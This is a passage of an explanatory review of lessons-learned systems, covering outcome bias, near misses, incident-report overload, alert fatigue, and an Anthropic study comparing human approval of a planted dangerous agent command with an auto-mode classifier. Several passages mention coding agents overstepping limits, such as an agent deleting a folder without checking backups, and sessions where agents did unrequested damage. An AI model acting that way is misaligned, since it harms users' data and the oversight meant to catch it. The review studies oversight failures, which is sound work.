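The company behind the offshore project, an oil and gas contractor that Buttler calls MarineOrg, tried two ways of collecting lessons at about the same time. Engineers could fill in a template in a repository whenever they liked over about five months. In a pair of workshops, a facilitator led groups through their most important topics one at a time. Both used much the same questions: what happened, what should have happened, why the two differed, what effect this had and what to do next time.

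| | Repository | Department workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons produced | 14, started by three people | About 25, written up from group discussion |
| Lessons a reviewer checked | 11 | 9 |
| Lessons accepted | 10, two of them after revision | 9 |
| Follow-up actions a reviewer checked | 2 | 2 |
| Follow-up actions accepted | 0 | 2 |

The template helped the people who used it. Some told the company's knowledge manager that the question about what should have happened made them stop and think. But most of the 13 engineers invited to use the repository never started a lesson. Three of the 14 entries had content in the wrong place, such as a sequence of events listed as a root cause. Some entries described incidents that the company did not count as lessons.

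The knowledge manager who ran the system thought the repository's lessons were not good enough and that the workshops had produced better ones. Yet reviewers had accepted all but one of the repository lessons they checked. Their criteria included whether a lesson was correct, new, detailed enough and easy to understand.

The knowledge manager thought the workshops did better because participants challenged one another, so some of the checking happened before anyone wrote the lesson down. The facilitator may also have helped. In the offshore project's workshops, which the department copied, the facilitator came from outside the project and told participants when their discussion was hard to follow. Buttler could not trace how much this improved the final text.

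A repository entry carried its author's name, but a workshop lesson blended several people's contributions, so a reader could not judge the expertise behind each one. MarineOrg dealt with this by attaching a contact person to each lesson. Its knowledge manager thought using a lesson to find the right person to talk to was easier than working from the text alone. This stops working once the contact leaves, and people leaving is one of the main reasons to write lessons down.

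The comparison is suggestive at best, because the groups discussed different subjects and only one person, who was closely involved in the program, judged the workshops better. In a survey, participants rated the workshop lessons only slightly positively, and seven of the nine respondents had helped to produce them. Buttler had also discussed the repository's design with the company and described the earlier sessions to the workshop facilitator. The thesis covers only efforts that produced written lessons, and Buttler reached the organizations largely through contacts, so collection probably goes worse elsewhere.

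### Better lessons that nobody used

There is much less evidence about the lessons' results than opinion about their quality. When Buttler asked what had come of the lessons from the offshore project and the department, the knowledge manager could not report any changes the company had made because of them. The department head who had wanted the lessons had moved to another job. On the offshore project, the employees responsible for turning lessons into actions found this hard because they knew their own part of the work but not the company as a whole.

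MarineOrg did use the lessons from another project, which involved similar construction work in the same oil and gas field in yearly campaigns. At the end of the second campaign, staff met to collect lessons for the third. Some were almost as short as the entry about "proper analysis". One was to overlap shifts by a set number of minutes, and another named documents a contractor had to share. The lessons barely described the events that led to them, but Buttler counts their use in the next campaign as evidence that such recommendations can work.

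These short entries were specific about what to do, and the project had assigned each action to a named person. Their readers also knew the background. Buttler suggests that a lesson may need to explain less when its users helped write it, though one project is weak evidence. If so, the context a lesson needs depends mostly on how much its reader already knows. An AI agent with no record of its earlier sessions needs as much context as a stranger would, even when it wrote the lesson itself.

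## Studies of people and organizations drawing the wrong lesson

A lesson can be clear, detailed and backed by documents and still be false. Suppose a hospital records this one: "Do not offer bypass surgery to a 55-year-old whose heart condition causes only chest pain. Such a patient died during the operation in March." A reviewer can confirm the age, the diagnosis and the death. But the death doesn't show that operating was a mistake, because a good decision can end badly by chance. And even if the advice is right for this hospital, it may be wrong for one with better surgeons. Psychologists have studied how people mistake luck for judgement, and management researchers have studied how firms apply their experience to cases it doesn't fit.

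### Judging a decision by its result

One of the five experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) used a case much like the hospital's. A 55-year-old man has chest pain that stops him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The man recovers in one version of the story and dies in the other.

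The operation looks sensible on these figures, since a 92 percent chance of 15 more years averages 13.8 years, compared with 10 years in pain without surgery. Twenty students rated the thinking behind the physician's decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Each student rated both versions, with other cases in between, and the experiment included six more pairs of this kind. In nearly half of all comparisons, students gave both versions the same rating. When their ratings differed, they favored the successful version almost five times as often as the failed one.

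Outcome bias means letting a result change one's view of a decision when the result is not evidence of how good the decision was. Hindsight bias, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975, is the tendency to think an event was more likely than one would have judged beforehand. Baron and Hershey told their participants the odds so that hindsight bias could not explain the results. Outside the laboratory, the two biases can combine. A reviewer who knows that a patient died may overestimate how risky the operation was, and may also judge the physician too harshly for taking a risk of that size.

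Readers of a medical story might still suspect that the physician knew something they did not. Baron and Hershey therefore asked 40 people to judge decisions about simple bets, with odds set by a fair roulette wheel. In one case, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The ratings also depended on how a declined bet would have turned out. Participants rated taking the guaranteed $200 at 15.1 if the bet would have paid nothing, but only 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

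The researchers asked eight of the students who had rated the surgery whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but all seven still showed the bias, as did all four of the students who believed they had ignored the outcomes. Telling reviewers to disregard outcomes is therefore probably not enough. Baron and Hershey suggest reviewing a bad result from the point of view of the person who made the decision, but they did not test whether this helps.

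Part of the explanation may be that people pay more attention to the arguments that fit the result. When 41 people rated the importance of reasons for and against each decision, they gave more weight to the reasons for a physician's choice to operate if the operation had succeeded. This did not happen when the patient made the choice, and the researchers could not say why.

In the final experiment, outcome bias led people to trust the worse decision-maker. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a classmate choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of them both, with a red card paying each of them $20. Half the cards in one deck were red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In two versions, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red cards, but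 it is a mistake after a red one. Yet when the classmate drew red, switched and drew red again, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again, and one became less willing. When the classmate drew black both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

These studies used small groups of students, who judged strangers' decisions from written descriptions. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment online with 692 people, showing each person only one outcome, and found the same effect. Someone who reviews lessons is in much the same position as these participants, reading about another person's decision when they already know how it turned out. Baron and Hershey did not test how people judge their own decisions, which is what an engineer does when writing up a project.

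Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence about a decision. If a reader can't tell what the decision-maker knew, a disaster is a good reason to suspect a mistake. Results from many similar decisions can also be used to estimate the odds, and the 8 percent figure would come from counting deaths over many operations. A hospital that performed 100 such operations would expect about eight deaths. If it wrote lessons only after failures, it would have about eight lessons against operating and none in favor. This worry is realistic, since Buttler found few positive lessons at MarineOrg.

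### Near misses that look like successes

Luck can also hide a bad decision. A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in failure but by chance did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly differently after a failure. If NASA staff regard a near miss as a success, they have little reason to write a lesson about it.

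In a further experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data about failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses. People who read it tended to choose a riskier option. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure.

Lowering the estimate a little could have been reasonable, because a lucky escape is evidence, though weak, that a danger is smaller than feared. Suppose a fault destroys one in 50 spacecraft that fly with it. Ten such flights would all return safely about 82 percent of the time, so ten safe returns do little to show whether the risk is one in 50 or zero.

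Foam had struck space shuttles on flights that landed safely before it fatally damaged Columbia. NASA staff were reporting few near misses when Columbia last launched, according to the engineering magazine Design World. NASA recorded and used near misses better when its leaders emphasized safety and the importance of the project. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people underestimate future dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur.

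A similar mistake could occur if an AI agent deleted a folder without checking for a backup and then completed its task. The run would be marked a success, and the model that writes the lessons might recommend the same shortcut next time. Researchers have since run an experiment on how chance affects the lessons agents write.

### Applying experience to the wrong case

In 1969 the tobacco company Philip Morris bought the brewer Miller, and the purchase went well. Ten years later it bought the soft-drink maker 7-Up, which it considered reasonably similar, and used the same approach to integration and marketing. It lost $25 million and sold the business. Psychologists call this negative transfer, meaning that learning from one task worsens performance on another.

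Corporate acquisitions are useful for studying this because many firms make several of them and share prices give a rough measure of how each one went. Haleblian and Finkelstein (1999), in *The Influence of Organizational Acquisition Experience on Acquisition Performance*, examined 449 acquisitions and found a U-shaped relationship between a firm's experience and its results. In its simplest form, an equation that tests for such a curve looks like this:

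performance = *a* + *b*₁ × (earlier acquisitions) + *b*₂ × (earlier acquisitions)² + other factors

The curve is a U if *b*₁ is negative and *b*₂ is positive, meaning that performance falls over a firm's first few acquisitions and rises again after many. The firms that did best had either no acquisition experience or a lot of it. Firms also did better when the company they bought resembled their earlier acquisitions.

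*Understanding acquisition performance* (Finkelstein and Haleblian, 2002) looked at 96 organizations and again found better results when acquisitions were similar. Across all 192 deals, buyers that had made an acquisition before did slightly worse than first-time buyers.

A few dissimilar precedents are plausibly worse than none. After one success, a firm like Philip Morris has a plan that worked but can't tell which parts of it depended on the product being beer. It may also study the next target less carefully because it thinks it already knows what to do. A first-time buyer has no plan to copy, so it has to study the target. A firm that has done dozens of deals has probably seen the plan fail somewhere and learned when not to use it.

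The curve has other possible explanations. For example, firms may stop buying if their early purchases go badly, in which case the most experienced buyers may have been good at it from the start.

Experience with one kind of deal can also hurt a firm in another. Zollo and Reuer (2010), in *Experience Spillovers Across Corporate Development Activities*, found that experience with alliances, in which firms cooperate but stay separate, helped buyers that ran an acquisition like a partnership. The same experience could hurt buyers that absorbed the acquired company more aggressively.

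### Banks that overestimated what they had learned

In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner dropped food into pigeons' cages at regular intervals, regardless of what the birds were doing. Many came to repeat what they had been doing when the food first arrived, such as walking in circles. The organization theorists Barbara Levitt and James March later used the term "superstitious learning" for cases where people are convinced they have learned something but are wrong about which actions caused which results.

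In *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, Zollo (2005) examined whether experience builds confidence faster than competence in American banks. The study covered 167 acquisitions by 29 banks between 1986 and 1995. Managers at each bank rated their past acquisitions on a five-point scale from "many problems" to "great". Zollo measured how each deal actually went by comparing the bank's share returns over the next three years with those of firms of similar size and valuation.

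The managers' ratings were almost unrelated to the share returns (a correlation of 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement). This is weaker evidence of self-deception than it seems, because a bank's share price reflects much more than one purchase.

Zollo's main equation predicts how a new acquisition will go from the share of the bank's earlier ones that its managers considered successful. It also allows the strength of that link to vary with the number of earlier deals, their variety, and how many written tools the bank had for acquisitions, such as checklists and integration manuals. Leaving out the control variables and the separate effects of experience, variety and tools, it is:

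performance = … + *S* × (−0.14 − 0.18*E* + 0.19*C* + 0.14*H*)

*S* is perceived past success, *E* is the number of earlier deals, *C* is the number of written tools and *H* is the variety of past deals. Each is measured in standard deviations from the average. The table compares two hypothetical banks that are alike except that one considers about 86 percent of its earlier deals successful and the other 48 percent. It shows how much better or worse the equation predicts the more satisfied bank will do on its next deal.

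| Both banks have | Difference in three-year return |
|---|---|
| About 11 earlier deals and 5 written tools | −14 percentage points |
| About 21 earlier deals and 5 tools | −32 points |
| About 11 earlier deals and 8 tools | +5 points |
| About 21 earlier deals and 8 tools | −13 points |

The more satisfied managers were with their record, the worse the next acquisition went, and this effect was stronger when the record was longer. Written tools and greater variety in past deals weakened it. Zollo concludes that banks with many more tools than average avoided the problem altogether. However, the last row suggests that banks with an unusually long record still had the problem, even with that many tools.

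A simpler explanation would be that good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Zollo answers that this would not explain why the link grew stronger with experience. The explanation is also weaker because the managers' ratings did not track actual returns. A bigger weakness of the study is that managers rated all their deals in a 1996 survey, so the ratings may not match what they believed when they made the next purchase. Banks that write manuals may also be better run in other ways. The published version, *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* (Zollo, 2009), reports the same pattern.

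### When experience helps

The trouble at Zollo's banks was with managers who thought well of their record, not with experience itself. Langosch and Tumlinson (2021), in *Does Experience Improve Acquisition Performance?*, combined 89 studies covering 83,132 acquisitions and found an average correlation of 0.03 between experience and performance, which is positive but too small to matter much to any one firm. They found no type of study in which experience reliably made results worse.

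Langosch and Tumlinson also found little support for the idea that experience with dissimilar deals does harm. The benefit of experience was larger in studies that covered many industries than in studies of a single industry, where one might expect past deals to be a better guide. This weakens the case for negative transfer but doesn't rule it out. They compared whole studies, so they couldn't see whether a particular deal resembled the buyer's previous one. A single correlation can also miss a U-shaped curve, because the falling and rising parts cancel out.

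Their results hint at the overconfidence that Zollo describes. Experience correlated with performance at 0.13 in studies where managers assessed their own deals, but at only 0.03, which was not statistically significant, in studies that used accounting ratios. Managers may see benefits that don't appear in the accounts, or experienced managers may rate themselves more generously.

Learning is clearer in other industries. In a 2010 study of rockets that carry satellites into orbit, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai found that organizations improved with experience and learned more from failed launches than from successful ones. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that airlines learned from accidents and from close calls in which the danger was obvious, but not from close calls that gave no clear warning, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement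 Still Needed* (2015). This fits the finding that people mistake near misses for successes.

Airlines and launch companies get clearer feedback than banks that buy competitors. A rocket either reaches orbit or doesn't, and investigators spend months finding out why an aircraft crashed. A bank usually merges the company it buys into its own operations, which makes that company's performance hard to judge. Airlines also fly so often that they can distinguish patterns from chance, while the average bank in Zollo's study had made about 11 acquisitions. Similarity between old and new cases probably also helps organizations learn, but the evidence is more mixed.

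A coding agent that runs the same tests hundreds of times is more like the airline, while an agent that advises on a company's strategy is more like the bank, so the strategy agent's lessons deserve more suspicion.

### Why written lessons might be better or worse

These studies all measured judgement or experience, and none examined a lessons-learned database. They show that intelligent people easily draw false lessons, but they don't show how many entries in a repository are false.

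Writing a lesson down might improve it. Zollo argues that producing a manual forces managers to spell out what they think caused what, and the banks with more written tools did better. But a manual that staff use and update is different from a database entry that nobody opens. Writing can also make a false lesson more harmful than a mistaken belief that mostly affects one manager's decisions, because a written lesson can reach people who never saw the original case and can't ask about it.

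The experiments on outcome bias apply most directly to reviewers, because reviewers, like the participants, judge decisions from written accounts. A reviewer who checked the hospital's lesson against the patient's file would find every stated fact correct. To discover that the advice was wrong, the reviewer would need the files of similar patients who had the operation and lived. A reviewer of an agent's lesson would likewise need records of other runs. Some researchers now test a lesson on other tasks to see how widely it applies before the agent keeps it.

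## Studies of reviewers who face too many items

Looking up similar cases takes time, and a reviewer with a long queue has little time for each item. This problem is familiar in hospitals, where staff file incident reports, short accounts of events that harmed a patient or could have, and someone has to work out which reports contain a lesson. Researchers have also studied doctors responding to on-screen warnings and programmers checking the work of AI agents.

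### Hospital reports that outnumber their readers

In a 1999 report, the US Institute of Medicine urged hospitals to collect incident reports, as airlines did. Mitchell, Schuster and colleagues interviewed 11 international experts on patient safety for *Patient safety incident reporting* (2015), including three who had contributed to the 1999 report. All 11 remarked on the unexpectedly large number of incident reports. Hospitals had too few trained analysts to read them, and many reports described mundane events because incidents were loosely defined. Doctors seldom reported anything, so the reports contained little about errors in diagnosis. Many of the experts also thought staff held back meaningful reports because they saw no action on the ones they filed.

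Staff in England recorded 829,300 patient safety events between January and March 2026, according to NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026). A national team of clinicians reviews around 32,000 records a year, according to NHS England's *Reviewing patient safety events and developing advice and guidance* (undated). That is about 1 percent of a year's events at the 2026 rate. Hospitals also examine their own reports, so some of the other 99 percent are read locally.

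Harm grades help staff decide which reports to read first. About 7,700 of the incidents in that quarter involved severe harm or death, or roughly 31,000 a year, and the national team can read about that many and few others. Reading the worst cases first is sensible, but it makes near misses easy to overlook. If a nurse gives a patient someone else's medicine and the patient is fine, the report is one of some 473,000 from that quarter that recorded no harm. The national team does read several thousand lower-harm reports a year that suggest a wider problem.

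Reading a small, well-chosen share may still be worthwhile. The health service estimates in its safety strategy that the advice and other outputs of this work save 160 lives and £13.5 million in treatment costs a year.

Individual hospitals have the same difficulty. Engstrom, Kenny and colleagues (2024), in *System-wide analysis of qualitative hospital incident data*, counted 1,245 incident reports in one month at an Australian hospital network with about 1,500 beds. They note that staff often analyze such reports on top of their usual jobs, and that a review can take months. *Acting between guidelines and reality*, an interview study, describes managers who wanted to analyze every report and reply to whoever had filed it, but had too many reports and left the "minor" ones alone.

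Engstrom's group tried software that sorts reports by the words that occur together in them. The first results mostly showed that the reports were about patients, nurses and wards. The researchers had to remove uninformative words in seven rounds, which took subject expertise and a lot of reading. After that, the software made it quick to answer specific questions. For example, staff suspected a problem involving scrubs, but a search found only four reports, all about different things.

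Macrae (2015), in *The problem with incident reporting*, argues that hospitals caused their own overload by treating a growing number of reports as a sign of a good safety culture. Falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million reports in the health service's national system, and another report of a common kind of fall adds little. Airline safety investigators, by contrast, worry that too many reports will hide the important ones. They also expect a first report to be inaccurate and treat it as a reason to investigate. In Macrae's view, hospitals "collect too much and do too little". This is an opinion article, and Macrae does not measure whether hospitals that collect fewer reports learn more from them.

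These studies show that many reports get little or no attention, but not whether review fatigue also makes people less careful with the reports they do read.

### Warnings that doctors override

Medical records software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations and reminds them of care that is due, such as a flu vaccination. Earlier research found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of such alerts. People usually blame "alert fatigue", a term that covers two explanations. Clinicians may be overloaded, with too much information to tell useful alerts from useless ones. Or they may have become desensitized, responding less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it.

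*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centers in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug warnings. The typical clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

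The results for reminders fit the overload explanation better. Acceptance was 30 percent lower for each additional reminder a clinician received per appointment. It was also 10 percent lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats. A busy schedule did not seem to lower acceptance, since clinicians with more appointments in a year were no less likely to accept a reminder.

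These are relative reductions. Suppose clinicians who get three reminders per appointment accept 20 percent of them. The same equation would predict 14 percent for clinicians who get four and about 10 percent for those who get five. Clinicians who get five reminders would then accept fewer per appointment (about 0.5) than those who get three (0.6).

However, Ancker's group compared clinicians with one another and did not change how many reminders anyone received. Clinicians with more reminders may have had patients who differed in ways the records didn't capture. A randomized trial that Ancker's group cites had a similar result. Researchers sent health workers public-health messages by email, fax or text, and each additional message per week cut the odds of recalling a message's content by 41 percent.

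Evidence for desensitization was weaker. The researchers followed six new reminders from the month they appeared, and only one, for flu vaccination, showed an early peak followed by a fall, probably because patients who came late in the season had already had the vaccine. Six reminders is a small sample, though. In an earlier trial, doctors received alerts to recruit patients for a clinical study, and their response rate fell from about 50 percent to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

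None of these figures measures how often clinicians were wrong. If a patient has refused a vaccine, the doctor is right to dismiss the next reminder about it. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder overrode 88 percent of its repeats, and the researchers did not check which of those decisions were mistakes.

In the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for another purpose. Some said that poor alerts caused them no fatigue, because they had stopped relying on them. A lack of complaints may therefore mean that people are ignoring the system.

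### One dangerous command among many safe ones

To measure how often reviewers miss a problem, researchers need to know where the problems are, so Anthropic planted one. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has usually asked for permission before running a command. In August 2026 the company began making "auto mode" the default for many customers. In this mode, a classifier, an automated check run by an AI model, decides whether an action can go ahead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) sets out Anthropic's evidence for the change.

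Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also ran its classifier on the same commands.

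The testers caught the command 13.6 percent of the time, and the classifier 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this study, people caught few of the commands that the classifier missed. They rejected 15 percent of the commands it blocked, but only 5 percent of those it allowed. Both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone.

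Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence of review fatigue in people who check an agent's actions. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. A stronger design would plant dangerous commands at several points in each session, although testers might then work out what the study was about.

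Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. Early in a session, testers already approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. Even if shorter sessions had kept everyone at the early detection rate, testers would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143 and still missed more than 870.

The testers may not have read the command, may have read it without understanding it, or may have assumed that nothing could go wrong in a test environment. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, and there is little other research to help decide between them. *Let the Agent Do It?*, from October 2026, notes that no previous study had examined how developers understand and decide on individual permission requests from coding agents.

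It is hard to know whether real users would do better. Having no code of their own to lose may have made the testers careless, but they also knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

The classifier's 89 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how many harmless commands it stopped, which the study's headline results do not include. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports tests in which the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

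Anthropic was also evaluating its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The vendor recorded the testers' decisions, and the gap between 14 and 89 percent is much too large to be chance. But Anthropic paid for the study and chose to compare the classifier with people who were clicking through prompts in a test environment. An expert with time to read each command would have done better than those testers.

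Lessons could be harder to review than commands, because a false lesson often reads as sensibly as a true one, while a reviewer can sometimes recognize a dangerous command from its text. But lessons could also be easier to review, because drafts can wait until the reviewer has time for them instead of interrupting someone who is trying to finish a job, as a permission prompt does.

### Why a rejection rate is not a detection rate

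Anthropic also reported that, in ordinary use, Claude Code users reject 3 percent of permission prompts but 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents for approval before starting work. The company takes the low rate for prompts as a sign that many users approve them by reflex. This may be true, but the rate alone isn't enough to establish it.

A rejection rate is the share of all items that people turn down. A detection rate is the share of bad items that they turn down. The two are related as follows:

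rejection rate = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Here *p* is the share of prompts that are dangerous, *d* is the detection rate, and *f* is the share of harmless prompts that users reject anyway, perhaps because they changed their minds about the task. The table applies this to two invented groups of users.

| | Dangerous prompts (*p*) | Detection rate (*d*) | Harmless prompts rejected (*f*) | Rejection rate |
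|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful users | 1% | 90% | 2.1% | 3% |
| Inattentive users | 1% | 14% | 2.9% | 3% |

Both groups reject 3 percent of prompts, although one catches nearly every dangerous prompt and the other almost none. The rejection rate is informative only if dangerous prompts are common. If one prompt in ten were dangerous, users who rejected 3 percent of prompts could catch at most 30 percent of the dangerous ones. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the rejection rate may set no limit on the share of dangerous prompts that users catch. The planted command was therefore needed to measure detection.

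Users may well pay more attention to plans than to permission prompts, but the gap between 3 and 39 percent could also arise because a plan contains many decisions and a user can object to any of them. If a plan had 16 steps and the user had an independent 3 percent chance of objecting to each one, the user would reject 39 percent of plans while paying no more attention to each step than to a permission prompt.

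Plans also involve matters of taste. A user might send back a safe plan because it uses the wrong library, or because reading it made them realize what they wanted. People who ask an agent for a plan may be the ones who most want to check its work. And a plan arrives before the agent has done anything, when changing course is still easy.

The figures for permission prompts also leave out people who have stopped reviewing. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off, and about half of active command-line users have created rules that approve some commands in advance. Users who still see every prompt may be more cautious than average, or may never have changed the settings.

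Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It had an AI model grade how much damage the agent did without the user explicitly asking for it. Serious damage of this kind appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and some of the difference may arise because people doing riskier work preferred manual approval.

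### Reviewers of AI-written code

Code review is closer to reviewing lessons, because the reviewer reads finished work and can comment on it or send it back. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten changes that AI agents proposed to public software projects between January and July 2025. The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half.

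The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half to 36.8 percent in the later half. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less so, and the rest did not change. From the first tenth of people's reviews to the last, requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent of reviews. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

In January 2025, people working on these projects approved agents' changes less often than changes written by humans, but by June they approved agents' changes about 10 percentage points more often. A general increase in leniency would not by itself explain this reversal. Agents' changes also did not get smaller, which rules out one reason they might have become easier to approve.

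Yu and colleagues think the fall in comments suggests habituation, meaning that people inspect less after many uneventful reviews. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, and the companies behind these agents updated them during 2025. The researchers had no measure of code quality, so they could not calculate a detection rate or rule out that reviewers were right to approve more. The median delay before a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, and much of that time was probably spent in a queue.

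A second analysis of the same data makes the decline seem less dramatic, because reviewers wrote fewer comments but the ones they wrote were about as specific as before. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) examined 10,104 of these reviewers' comments and measured how varied the vocabulary was, how often a comment named a particular file or piece of code, and whether it asked a question or requested a change. None of these measures declined steadily with experience. The average comment had 17.6 words in the first tenth of people's reviews and 17.5 in the last.

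That would make fatigue hard for a manager to notice. A tired reviewer's comments will seem as sensible as ever, because they don't show which problems the reviewer overlooked. The researchers did find that each person's comments changed over time, but the direction varied from person to person. A program that used these changes to tell early comments from late ones did only slightly better than one that always guessed "late".

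Programmers report that this work wears them out. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which gathers practitioners' comments, quotes one who felt more drained after a few hours of reading AI-generated code than after twice as long writing code. Part of the reason is that the code comes without an explanation of why it was written that way. A colleague could explain, but with AI-generated code the reviewer has to work out the purpose from the code before judging whether the code achieves it. A reviewer given a draft lesson without its run record would be in much the same position.

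## Trials of debriefs, checklists and delivery at the point of decision

Audits and surveys can show that a lessons-learned system is failing, but finding out which changes would help takes a trial, which compares results with and without a change. Researchers have run very few trials on lessons databases. They have run many more on debriefs, in which people discuss something they have just done, and on surgical checklists, which turn lessons from past operations into routine steps.

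### Getting a lesson to the person who needs it

Aha and colleagues use the term "lesson distribution gap" for an organization's failure to get a lesson it already has to someone who could use it, when and where the lesson applies. They attribute much of the gap to standalone search tools, which help only if a person believes the database is worth searching, thinks of searching it at the right moment, has the time and skill to find the lesson, and interprets it correctly. If each of these four conditions held 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, people would find and correctly interpret only about 24 percent of useful lessons.

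An organization can close the gap by writing the lesson into official procedure, as the Army does. But this requires the people who handle lessons to work closely with the people who write procedures, and in many organizations they don't. Six of NASA's ten centers had not linked lessons to their engineering standards.

An organization can also send lessons out, for instance by email. The recipient then has to work out when a lesson applies, remember it when such a situation comes up, perhaps months later, and use it properly. Sending more lessons probably makes this harder. In the trial of public-health messages that Ancker's group cites, health workers remembered each message less well when they got more of them.

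Aha and colleagues preferred to deliver lessons at the point of decision, showing someone a lesson when they face the choice it concerns instead of waiting for them to search for it. They built a tool that did this and tested it in 2001. They said nobody had previously tested whether using lessons led to better plans.

### The Navy experiment

The tool was part of a program for planning the evacuation of civilians from a dangerous area. A planner started with a large task and broke it into smaller ones, answering questions about the situation along the way. The tool stored each lesson under the task it applied to and listed the lesson's conditions as questions and answers.

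When the planner reaches the task of packing medical supplies, the tool compares that task and the planner's earlier answers with its lessons. If the lesson about medical supplies in the tropics matches closely enough, the tool shows it. If the planner accepts the suggestion, the tool changes the plan.

Aha and colleagues found about 56 lessons on evacuations among the 5,120 in the Navy's repository and used 11 of them. They had no military planners to work with, so they wrote a program to simulate the user. It planned evacuations for 100 randomly chosen situations, once with the lessons and once without. Another program estimated how each plan would turn out. Its estimates were partly random, so the researchers ran it ten times on each plan. Every lesson came up at least once, and the average plan used about three.

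| Average result | Without lessons | With lessons | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the operation | 39 h 50 min | 32 h 48 min | −18% |
| Time until evacuees get medical help | 29 h 37 min | 24 h 13 min | −18% |
| Casualties among evacuees | 11.5% | 8.7% | −24% |
| Casualties among friendly forces | 9.4% | 6.6% | −30% |
| Casualties among enemies | 3.1% | 3.1% | +2% |

The researchers report both time savings as significant at *p* < 0.1, meaning that differences at least this large would occur less than 10 percent of the time if the lessons had no effect. The usual threshold is 5 percent. The results meet the 10 percent threshold only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that lessons make plans slower. With a two-sided test, their statistics (*t* = 1.60 and *t* = 1.39) give *p*-values of about 0.11 and 0.17. The researchers tested only the first of each plan's ten runs,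 so a test on all the data might have been more convincing. They report no test for the casualty figures.

A bigger problem is that the researchers built the evaluator partly from the available lessons. For example, it made enemy attacks more likely when a plan used land transport. That rule would make a lesson advising planners to avoid roads look useful whether or not the lesson holds in real evacuations. The experiment therefore shows that the tool could match lessons to suitable situations, but it can't show that the lessons were true.

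The researchers also chose lessons that were clear enough for them to relate to a plan. This excluded about 80 percent of the lessons on evacuations, though some of those may have been irrelevant to these plans. The tool would have found no conditions to match in an entry like "Proper analysis before scoping project solution".

A simulated user also doesn't get tired of prompts. Medical reminders reach clinicians at the point of decision, while they are dealing with the relevant patient, but the typical clinician in Ancker's study dismissed most of them. A planner who saw three well-chosen lessons in an 18-step plan might be more receptive, but would probably become less so if the tool drew on all 5,120 lessons.

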